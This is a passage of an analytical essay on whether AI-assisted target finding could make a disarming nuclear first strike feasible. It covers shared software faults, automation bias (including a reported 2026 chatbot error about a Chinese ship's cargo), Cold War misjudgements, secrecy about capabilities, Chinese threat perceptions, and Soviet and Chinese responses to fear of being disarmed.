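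The attacker's success rate has to cover every step from first detection to impact. If the attacker got each of six steps right 99 percent of the time, it would destroy only 94 percent of the launchers. Firing two weapons at each target would help if one malfunctioned, but not if the attacker had never found the launcher. Missile defence might stop a few missiles from the surviving launchers, but it could also fail.

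Boyd argues that even a perfect strike on launchers would not rule out nuclear retaliation. The opponent might have spare warheads in storage, shorter-range weapons, or material to build a crude bomb and smuggle it into an American port months later. He puts China's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at about 1.8 tons, enough for about 225 bombs at roughly 8 kilograms each. He concedes that building and delivering one after a nuclear attack would be difficult. This kind of retaliation seems much less certain than a missile from a surviving launcher, but the possibility makes it harder for an attacker to be sure that the danger has passed.

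The survivors might not retaliate. If an attack had spared their cities, leaders with three missiles left might hold fire for fear of losing everything else. Boyd describes a similar debate in South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. It planned to threaten to use them if Soviet-backed forces invaded, but one official thought that carrying out the threat would be suicidal and that surrender would be better. Boyd argues that an attacker can't count on such restraint from people who have just suffered a nuclear attack, especially if local commanders have lost contact with their government. That argument is convincing for an attacker that can't accept losing a city, but one trying only to limit damage would still see the chance of restraint as an added benefit.

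### Mistakes that affect every launcher

The table assumes that mistakes are independent, as if the attacker rolled separate dice for each launcher. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of a single fault, such as a successful deception, that cuts the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 50 percent. If the fault doesn't occur, 2.5 of the 50 launchers survive on average. If it does, 25 survive. The overall average rises from 2.5 to 4.75:

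0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 25 = 4.75

The average number of surviving launchers understates the danger to the attacker. The chance that ten or more survive is about 1 in 6,000 if mistakes are independent, but about 1 in 10 with the shared fault. The shared fault lowers the chance that none survives only from 8 to 7 percent, but it also caps that chance at 90 percent, even if AI makes the attack flawless in every other way.

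An AI system is likely to repeat the same mistake across many launchers because the attacker would probably use the same software to look for all of them. If the software mistakes one well-disguised launcher for a timber lorry, it will probably miss others with the same disguise, and a defender that found such a disguise would use it on as many launchers as possible. A faulty software update or an error in a shared map could also cause the system to miss many launchers at once, without any action by the defender.

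Human analysts share blind spots too, since they have similar training and read the same intelligence. But a large group is more likely to include someone who notices something odd about one of the lorries. An attacker could imitate this variety by using several AI systems with different designs and sensors. That would help, but less than it seems if the systems had all learned from the same peacetime pictures of launchers.

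Shared mistakes can also mislead an attacker about how many launchers it has missed. Suppose radar finds 45 launchers and radio intercepts find 44, with 40 found by both. Radio intercepts therefore found about 89 percent of the launchers that radar found. If the two methods miss launchers independently, the 44 found by radio intercepts should also be about 89 percent of all launchers, which puts the total at about 50. The attacker has found 49 different launchers, so it would conclude that it was missing only one. But ten more could be sitting in tunnels with their radios off, where neither method would find them, and the estimate would still be 50.

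### Why nobody can rehearse the whole strike

An attacker can test a lot in advance by flying its missiles, hunting for its own trucks on a training range and secretly tracking the opponent's launchers for years. The tracking is especially valuable because it uses the real targets, but it won't reveal disguises that the opponent is saving for a war.

To be 95 percent confident of destroying at least 99.8 percent of launchers, an attacker would need about 1,500 realistic, independent tests in a row without a failure. That may be possible for a computer vision system that looks at photographs, but not for the full sequence of finding, following and destroying a launcher while its crew is trying to escape.

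Testing for shared faults is even harder. A thousand launchers in one exercise might all benefit from the same lucky conditions, so the exercise counts as only one test for shared faults. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a shared fault was below 10 percent, the attacker would need 29 full rehearsals without one, and the opponent would have to take part in all of them without learning anything.

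Simulation can't make an attacker certain that a first strike will work. AI could simulate the attack millions of times, with different weather, routes and equipment failures, and this would probably expose many weaknesses in the plan. But if the defender uses a disguise that nobody on the attacking side has thought of, the simulation will leave it out, and more runs won't reveal it.

*Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle* (Loss 2019) argued that AI would improve counterforce only marginally, because its technical limits prevented the certainty a disarming strike requires. Image recognition has improved so much since then that the gains may no longer be marginal. The paper's conclusion about certainty holds up better, because an attacker still could not test the whole strike.

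### The false report about a Chinese ship

Leaders might overestimate the chance that a first strike will work. People tend to give a computer's answer more weight than it deserves and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. Suppose a planning system gives a president a 97 percent chance that no enemy launcher will survive. If there is one chance in five that the system's assumptions are badly wrong, the true chance of success is at most about 80 percent. But the president would still see 97 percent, and advisers who had used the same system might not offer an independent opinion.

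The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence, as well as in nuclear command systems, could create false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. Boyd cites two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Nie Hongyi, who raised this worry before the present generation of AI. They feared that American leaders didn't clearly understand the limits of their offensive forces and might wrongly think they could neutralise China's retaliation.

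A recent American case shows that a false answer from AI can lead to preparations for military action. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four sources familiar with the episode. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it.

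An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The analyst used it to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the usual format, and sent the report up the chain of command.

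Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or what the ship was really carrying.

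The episode is good evidence that people in a military organisation can trust an AI-generated claim too much. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot worked under direct human supervision. The analyst and the commanders who planned the boarding were supposed to catch the error, but the report looked like any other. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no standard joint rules for catching AI mistakes in target selection. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

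A chatbot's misreading of cargo information is weak evidence about whether AI can find missile launchers. The chatbot has little in common with a program that searches radar images for vehicles, and a single failure can't establish an error rate for either. The chatbot also reported something that wasn't there, whereas a disarming strike fails when the attacker misses real launchers. False reports could still matter in a first strike, because an attacker that mistook ten decoys for launchers would think it had found more of the force than it had.

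A second case from 2026 did involve targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of experienced people makes automation bias more dangerous because fewer people can tell when the computer is wrong.

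Officials could also become too suspicious of AI. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned that adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A leader who knows that any image or intercept might be fake has more reason to doubt a plan that depends on thousands of them. This doubt could discourage a first strike, but it could also lead officials to dismiss true evidence that a crisis was easing.

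### When a leader might settle for less

No country has attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal, which suggests that uncertainty is a powerful restraint. But Loss warns that AI-assisted counterforce might look "good enough" to leaders who believe an enemy nuclear attack is imminent. They would then be comparing a flawed first strike with absorbing a full attack.

Suppose the opponent has 50 launchers with one warhead each. If the attacker strikes, the opponent will fire everything that survives. If the attacker waits, there is some chance that the opponent will fire all 50. The table shows how high that chance must be before striking first looks better to each of two kinds of leader. The figures account for the 10 percent risk of a shared fault.

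| Chance of destroying each launcher without the fault | Leader who wants as few warheads as possible to land, on average | Leader who wants the best chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 93% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 46% |
| 99.8% | 5.2% | 19% |

A leader who wants as few warheads as possible to land would strike with a 95 percent success rate even if war was unlikely, because losing about five cities on average is better than a one in ten chance of losing 50. A leader who can't accept losing any city would wait until war was almost certain. Better AI matters much more to the second leader, because raising the success rate from 95 to 99 percent halves how likely war must be before that leader would strike.

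These figures make a first strike look more attractive than it would be. They leave out the people it would kill in the other country, the danger to allies and any missiles on submarines. They are also based on a success rate that stays the same as war approaches, but a state that expects an attack is likely to move its launchers out of their garrisons. The strike would therefore tend to be least effective at the time when leaders had the most reason to consider it.

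Boyd doubts that American leaders would accept such risks, given how they respond to the threat of nuclear terrorism. President Obama said that one nuclear weapon exploding in a city would devastate "our very way of life", and the United States has paid for radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union. Yet it also keeps forces suited to a first strike, which could bring much worse retaliation. Boyd thinks one of these attitudes must be insincere, and that any state able to explode a single bomb in an American city may be able to deter the United States.

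Lieber and Press, whom Boyd quotes, reply that wars always begin with at least one country taking a tremendous risk, often bigger than losing a city. They cite both world wars. Boyd objects that they have to go back seven decades for examples. That is fair, but the lack of recent examples may only mean that no nuclear-armed leader since then has been sure enough that war was coming.

The inconsistency is also less clear than Boyd suggests. A leader can be horrified by the loss of one city and still strike first to avoid losing fifty. In the table, even the leader who can't accept any loss strikes if war seems likely enough. Boyd accepts that striking first takes no great tolerance for risk when an attack is imminent, because some damage is inevitable. His argument works best against a surprise attack in peacetime or an attempt to win a crisis with nuclear threats.

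The decision to strike then depends on how leaders judge whether an attack is coming. A false AI-generated report that an opponent was preparing to launch could persuade a leader to accept a strike that had looked far too risky the day before. After the report about the Chinese ship, officials had time to re-examine the evidence before anyone boarded it, but they might have only minutes if they thought enemy missiles were about to launch.

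## How do rivals judge a capability they cannot see?

Leaders who consider a first strike, or fear one, act on what they believe about the other side's forces. During the Cold War those beliefs were often wrong. American officials overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles, while many American experts underestimated how much their own intelligence services could find. Soviet leaders worried about a surprise attack that Washington did not intend to launch. Photographs eventually corrected some of these errors, but they show very little about software.

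### What Americans got wrong about Soviet forces

The bomber gap owed much to a Soviet air show in July 1955, where ten of the new Bison bombers flew past. By the usual account, they then circled back out of sight and flew past again with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American intelligence soon projected several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by the end of the decade, but the Soviet Union built fewer than 200. The missile gap came next, as Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In early 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but satellites had found only eight by the Berlin crisis that year.

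*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* recounts how photographs from the U-2 spy plane ended the bomber gap scare, and how the Corona satellites, which began photographing the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960, ended the missile gap scare. American estimates of existing Soviet forces became remarkably accurate, but there were fierce arguments about what forces the Soviets would have a few years later.

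RAND's analysts, who underrated American intelligence on Soviet air bases, also assumed that Moscow had planned those bases mainly to keep them secret and less vulnerable. Andrew Marshall, who was better informed, wrote in 1960 that the Soviet bombers had no ground alert and needed six to eight hours just to load, which made them "sitting ducks". Like those who believed in the bomber and missile gaps, the analysts overestimated Soviet competence.

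The "window of vulnerability" lasted much longer, because it concerned something a camera couldn't record. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began putting several warheads on each of its large land-based missiles. American intelligence could count the missiles well enough, but it had to estimate how accurate they were. The usual measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within distance *r*, then:

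chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((*r* ÷ CEP)²)

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, compared the American estimates with records that a Soviet defence official, Vitalii Kataev, had kept.

| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, deployed from 1974 | 470 m, later about 400 m | 650–700 m |
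| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

A 150-metre difference in missile accuracy can more than triple the number of silos that survive an attack. Suppose a warhead has to land within 300 metres of a silo to destroy it, and the attacker aims two at each of America's 1,000 silos. About 140 silos survive if the CEP (the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land) is 250 metres, and about 460 survive if it is 400 metres.

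In 1981 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union could expect to destroy 75 to 80 percent of American missile silos in this way, and would reach 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that it barely reached 75 to 80 percent in 1991. By then, fear that the silos were vulnerable had helped to justify two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident II.

Politics pushed the estimates in the same direction. In 1976 Team B, a panel set up to offer an alternative reading of the intelligence, argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies thought. It also influenced official estimates of Soviet intentions, which came to say that the Soviets aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Soviet denials had almost no effect. Even a flawless attack on the silos would have left American submarines and bombers able to destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet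 economy by value, but this did little to calm the debate.

Podvig's records are better evidence of what the missiles could do than of what Moscow wanted. Better accuracy was a main goal of the 1977 improvements, so the Soviet Union may have wanted a counterforce capability and fallen short. But he also describes a long internal argument around 1970 that ended in a decision to put the new missiles in hardened silos so they could survive an attack and retaliate. Washington could therefore see the programme as offensive even if Moscow considered it defensive.

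### How seriously did Moscow take American counterforce?

Soviet leaders had better grounds for worry, since American submarines really were following theirs. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that Soviet officials took American counterforce seriously throughout the later Cold War. Many Western theorists thought that by the 1970s both superpowers were securely in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Green and Long found that Soviet officials were much less sure they could keep a second-strike force safe as American missiles and sensors improved.

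The American and Soviet governments were looking at roughly the same forces, and each was most impressed by its own weaknesses. Andrian Danilevich, a general on the Soviet General Staff, told American interviewers after the Cold War about a 1972 briefing for the Soviet leadership. The General Staff said that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and leave a thousandth of the country's strategic forces. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev's hand shook and that he asked the defence minister more than once whether this was really only an exercise. McNamara had written a few years earlier that even if the United States struck first, Soviet retaliation would kill tens of millions of Americans.

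Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, reached a similar conclusion from archives on both sides. She found that a durable balance was technically in place by the early to mid-1960s, but that neither government ever reached a steady consensus that it would last. Officials could doubt that their forces would be safe in ten years without expecting an attack that year, and there is less evidence that they feared an imminent attack.

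Most of the evidence comes from Operation RYAN, whose name is a Russian abbreviation for a nuclear missile attack. In 1981 the KGB told its officers in Western capitals to watch for signs of a first strike, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual drives to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was likely. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow became more alarmed.

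The KGB also had a computer model that, according to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, combined some 40,000 weighted items of data into a single figure for Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet officials considered 60 percent safe and 40 percent dangerous, and in 1984 the figure was 45. The model could make many uncertain judgements look like one precise measurement.

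In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

Several historians doubt that Able Archer came close to causing a war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet-bloc intelligence services understood it well enough to recognize it as an exercise. He also found that the KGB was still building up RYAN in 1983, so it was not the well-developed warning system that later accounts describe. Vojtech Mastny, in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009), found little sign that the Soviet leadership thought an attack was imminent.

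Those who doubt that war was close in 1983 have the better case, since nobody has produced evidence that Soviet leaders considered launching. But important Soviet military records remain closed, and the alert did happen. RYAN is troubling even if 1983 was fairly safe. An intelligence service that looks for signs of a coming attack will find some, because routine activity, such as officials working late, is common in rich countries and can look like preparation.

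### Whether to reveal a secret capability

Some of these misjudgements arose because states kept useful secrets. A method of tracking submarines, unlike a tank, may stop working once the enemy knows about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) sets out the resulting choice. A state that hides such a capability keeps its military value but can't use it to deter anyone. If the state only claims to have it, the rival probably won't believe the claim. A demonstration is more convincing, but it may show the rival what to fix. The Soviet spy ring in the US Navy revealed American tracking ability as a demonstration would have, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it then lost.

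They suggest asking whether the capability is unique and how easily the rival could counter it. Two cases from the early 1980s show how the answers can differ.

According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING, which could have interfered with the control of Soviet nuclear forces. Moscow could probably have fixed the weaknesses quite easily, so Washington said nothing. In 1983, by contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted conversations from Soviet air defence to show that Moscow was lying. This gave away little, because the ability to listen in was not unique and the Soviet air defence forces were too rigid to change their procedures quickly.

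In their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long expect states to signal a capability more often when it can be duplicated and the rival may be slow to respond. A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let Moscow learn that stealth aircraft were effective but fed it misleading details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter them. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken adds that partial disclosure can lead a rival to waste money defending against something it only half understands.

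Target-finding software seems closer to CANOPY WING than to the air-defence intercepts. Suppose an American program recognised Chinese launchers mainly by the spacing of vehicles in their convoys. If China learned this, it could change the spacing the next day. The United States would have a strong reason to keep quiet about the program, at least until a crisis. Washington might then show Beijing a list of launcher locations to prove that the program worked without explaining how. But the launchers would presumably start moving at once, and China would begin testing every explanation it could think of for how they had been found.

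Secrecy also misleads a government's own officials. Green and Long note that participants in classified war games often lack clearance for the most secret programmes, so the organisers tell them to trust that a capability exists and will work. One war-gamer called this "magic pixie dust". An official who knows a target-finding program only through such assurances could easily think it infallible, or leave it out of a plan altogether.

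### Why AI is harder to judge than a missile

American intelligence could count Soviet missile silos and watch test flights, yet it misjudged the missiles' accuracy badly enough to change the projected outcome of a war. Rivals can observe much less of an AI capability, because an improved program can reach every analyst's computer overnight without changing anything visible in a satellite photograph.

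This makes silence almost useless as reassurance. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has built a large new silo field. If satellites would spot such a field 95 percent of the time, seeing nothing should be very comforting:

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1%

Now suppose the state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a program that can find mobile launchers, and that the rival would manage to keep such a program secret 90 percent of the time. Hearing nothing barely changes the estimate:

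(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

Computer chips are the closest equivalent to missile silos that outsiders can count. Large data centres are easy to see, and export records give some idea of who has the best chips. But a data centre that searches radar images for missile launchers looks much like one that runs a chatbot. Outsiders also can't tell much from the number of chips about whether the search program has good images to learn from.

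Two copies of the same program can perform very differently if one has learned from years of secret radar images of real launchers and the other from photographs on the internet. The hider doesn't know which images the seeker has, and the seeker doesn't know which disguises the hider is saving for a war, so neither can know the program's true success rate. A spy who stole the trained program could help the hider a lot by letting it test the program on pictures of its own launchers, though that advantage might last only until the next update.

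Either side can also rig a demonstration. Mahnken discusses the Homing Overlay Experiments, American missile-defence tests of 1983 and 1984, as a case of selective disclosure. Congressional auditors later found that the Pentagon had planned to set off explosives in the target if the interceptor came close but missed, so that Soviet observers would think it had scored a hit. The first interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and the auditors concluded that the hit in the final test was real. An AI demonstration would be far easier to rig because the organiser can choose the images, and spectators can't tell whether the program was trained on them.

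Public claims about military AI are a poor guide too. Companies want to sell it, officials want budgets for it, and analysts in rival countries may want budgets to counter it, so all of them have reasons to exaggerate what it can do. But a rival that discounts every claim could also be badly wrong, since AI has often improved faster than sceptics expected.

Governments also have to forecast what AI will be able to do decades from now, because a submarine they order today may be in service in the 2060s. The Cold War record on such forecasts is discouraging. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, notes that in 1959, two years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, few people would have believed that the United States would thoroughly dominate the military use of space within 20 years. It did, and he thinks historians still can't fully explain why.

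Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that beliefs about technical progress can matter as much as the progress itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he describes a typical life cycle in which people first overestimate a new technology, which he calls a "hype period", and later may underestimate it, a "trust gap". Users stop checking for errors during the hype period and ignore a tool that could help them during the trust gap.

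Horowitz writes mainly about how armed forces see their own systems, but the idea applies to rivals too. The two sides may be at different points in the cycle, and that mismatch could cause trouble whether or not the system works. If American commanders thought a tracking program was unreliable while Chinese commanders thought it was excellent, China might take drastic precautions against an attack that Washington would never attempt. If the views were reversed, Washington might threaten China with a capability that Beijing didn't believe in, and neither side would understand why the other wouldn't back down.

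States can overestimate a capability only so much. Horowitz notes that armed forces test important systems strictly and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. But those tests mostly inform the owner, because a rival doesn't see the results and would have reason to distrust them if the owner published them.

### What Chinese researchers think American AI can do

The best public evidence on Chinese beliefs is a 23 November 2026 *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the review. Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, found military researchers warning that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told him that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder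 for those missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". This is good evidence that some people at an important military institution fear a much faster American decision, but it is not evidence that the United States can make one or is trying to.

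There are good reasons to doubt the figure. AI could sort warning data and compare options faster, but a president would still need time to think and to talk to advisers. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The claim also matters less for a disarming strike, because a president planning to strike first can take days to decide, while one under attack has only minutes. AI would threaten Chinese launchers mainly by finding them sooner.

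It is also hard to know how widely Chinese leaders share these fears. Military researchers may exaggerate a threat to win funding, as KGB officers exaggerated to satisfy Moscow, and newspapers are more likely to report a study that warns of something new. American analysts have particular reason for caution, because Team B's picture of Soviet intentions now looks inaccurate. However, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also told the *Times* that the risks are a serious concern there, so the worry extends beyond military journals.

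AI adds to a list of older Chinese worries. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes American efforts to detect Chinese submarines and watch mobile missiles from space as part of a damage-limitation strategy, and says that missile defence alarms Chinese experts most. When Milne interviewed American and Chinese experts and former officials before 2017, both groups mostly accepted that each country could devastate the other, but neither was sure this would last. Rapid progress in AI gives people who already had such doubts a new reason for them.

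In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Zhao (2026) explains why the American and Chinese governments draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. Chinese analysts generally judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think American strategy does both. American debates about "nuclear primacy", meaning the ability to disarm an opponent, and official talk of damage limitation have strengthened this view.

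Officials in Washington see damage limitation as a sensible use of superior forces and deny seeking to fight and win a nuclear war. They tend to assume that China, like any nuclear power, would use its weapons for coercion and would threaten escalation if it were losing a conventional war. Each government thinks it is merely responding to the other. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 drew attention to how little outsiders know about why China is expanding its arsenal.

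Software for finding missiles would probably widen this gap. The United States has a conventional reason to track China's mobile launchers in a war over Taiwan, since many of them would be firing non-nuclear missiles at its bases and ships. But a program that can find conventional launchers can probably be trained to find nuclear ones. American officials might see the program as a way to defend an airfield, while Chinese officials might, with equally good reason, see it as a step towards a disarming strike.

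Better communication would help, but it can fail even when both sides are trying. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that Swaine helped organise with American and Chinese teams. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation proves little about how real governments would behave, but these participants had more time and less to lose than leaders in a real crisis.

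Shared terms can also hide disagreement. In the arms-control talks of the 1980s, both superpowers said they wanted "strategic stability". *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that they meant different things by it, and that the 1991 treaty followed the American definition and helped shift the balance against Moscow. Chinese officials who know this history have some reason to be wary when Washington uses the same phrase with them.

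AI could also make it harder to tell who caused an incident and whether it was deliberate. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A government that already believed its rival was using AI to prepare a first strike would be much less likely to conclude that the interference was an accident.

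If the United States had no program for finding Chinese missiles, it would still struggle to convince Beijing of that. In the 1970s the Soviet Union couldn't persuade Washington that its missiles were less accurate than Americans thought, although it had test results it could have handed over to prove it. The United States would have no such proof, because even if it let Chinese inspectors examine one program, they couldn't rule out another somewhere else.

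## What do states do when they fear being disarmed?

A government that can't tell whether its rival could disarm it still has to decide how to protect itself. The Soviet Union faced this problem for most of the Cold War, and nearly everything it did to make its forces safer either cost money or raised the risk of accidental war. China is now taking several of the same steps, and AI may add others that are more dangerous.

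### How the Soviet Union protected its missiles

The simplest response was to build more weapons. The Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles during the Berlin crisis of 1961. By 1972 it had 1,618 intercontinental missile launchers in service or under construction, compared with 1,054 for the United States. This gave an attacker far more targets to destroy. But to many American officials, a force of that size looked like preparation for a first strike, and it contributed to the "window of vulnerability" scare.

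The Soviet Union also put several warheads on each missile, which was cheaper than building a missile for each warhead but made each silo a more valuable target. Its largest missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten warheads, and the Soviets had 308 of these missiles at the peak. By aiming two warheads at each silo, an attacker could use 616 warheads to threaten about 3,080.

Harder silos helped for a while. Close to a nuclear explosion, blast pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so a silo that can withstand eight times the pressure survives at half the distance. If a warhead destroys a silo by landing within 300 metres of it, and half of all warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, each warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying its silo. If hardening cuts the lethal distance to 150 metres, the chance falls to 22 percent. But the attacker can get back to 63 percent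 by doubling its accuracy, so that half its warheads land within 125 metres. The American MX missile, which entered service in 1986, was about that accurate.

Mobile launchers avoided this race, but they carried far fewer warheads. The SS-25 had one, so matching a single SS-18 took ten launchers, each with its own crew and escort. A launcher parked in its garrison was also easier to destroy than a missile in a silo.

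The Soviet Union also prepared to launch on warning, which means firing retaliatory missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. Even a weak silo is then good enough, because it is empty when the attacker's warheads hit. But an American land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could take less than half that, so Soviet leaders might have had only a few minutes to decide. Gottemoeller's *The Standstill Conundrum* describes a slightly later option, launch under attack, in which a state fires as the first warheads explode on its territory.

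A false alarm could therefore start a war. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five.

How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years and would detect 99 percent of real attacks. If the chance of an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, only about 1 percent of alarms are real. But if leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that week at 1 in 10, they should conclude that an alarm is 98 percent likely to be real. If they had misread the crisis and the true chance that week was 1 in 1,000, about two in three alarms would be false.

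Launch on warning also fails if the attack kills the leaders or cuts their communications before they can give the order. The Soviet Union guarded against such a decapitating strike with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that the system monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it couldn't reach the leadership, automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating it.

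Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even if the country's leaders died, may have made a hasty launch less likely because leaders who doubted an alarm could wait. But it might have left the decision to retaliate to a few officers in a bunker who knew only that there seemed to have been explosions and that they had lost contact with Moscow. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an American attack.

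### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both want peace might still attack each other. He imagined an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

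The table gives an illustrative nuclear version. It shows how many cities a state loses, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | 50 |
| **State strikes** | 20 | 40 |

The state would wait if it were sure that its rival would wait, but it would strike if it were sure that its rival would strike, because losing 40 cities is better than losing 50. If it is unsure, the choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival will strike. On average, the state loses 50*p* cities if it waits and 20(1 − *p*) + 40*p* if it strikes, so striking is better when *p* is above two thirds.

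Better counterforce lowers that threshold. If AI helped the state find more of its rival's missiles, so that it would lose 5 cities instead of 20 if it struck a rival that was waiting, the threshold would fall to one third. Suppose its leader sees a 20 percent chance that the rival wants war, which isn't enough to justify a strike. But the rival may be able to make the same calculation, so the leader sees a further 15 percent chance that it will strike out of fear. The total is 35 percent, just above the threshold, although neither side may have wanted a war.

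If both sides' forces were so well protected that a state would lose 50 cities whether or not it struck first, striking first would never be worthwhile. Schelling concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons rather than people. By this standard, the Soviet Union's mobile launchers made a crisis safer, while its silo-based missiles with multiple warheads made it more dangerous. Launch on warning removed much of the reward for a deliberate attack but made accidental war more likely.

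### Why is China building more weapons?

China's recent nuclear buildup looks a lot like the Soviet response. Its arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos in three desert fields, and according to the Pentagon it has also begun building a launch-on-warning capability.

Hui Zhang, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, thinks China is expanding its nuclear force mainly because it fears for that force's survival. In Zhang's account, Beijing has always built its force against whichever country it sees as its main enemy. After border clashes in 1969, that was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, once Chinese leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped building up the force and producing material for bombs. They had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but at the time it was nearly an ally.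 After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

If Zhang is right, Chinese leaders decided roughly how much to build before the recent progress in AI, and did so because they feared American missile defence and counterforce in general. AI could still make the buildup larger, since Zhang expects its extent to depend heavily on which defences and counterforce capabilities the United States builds.

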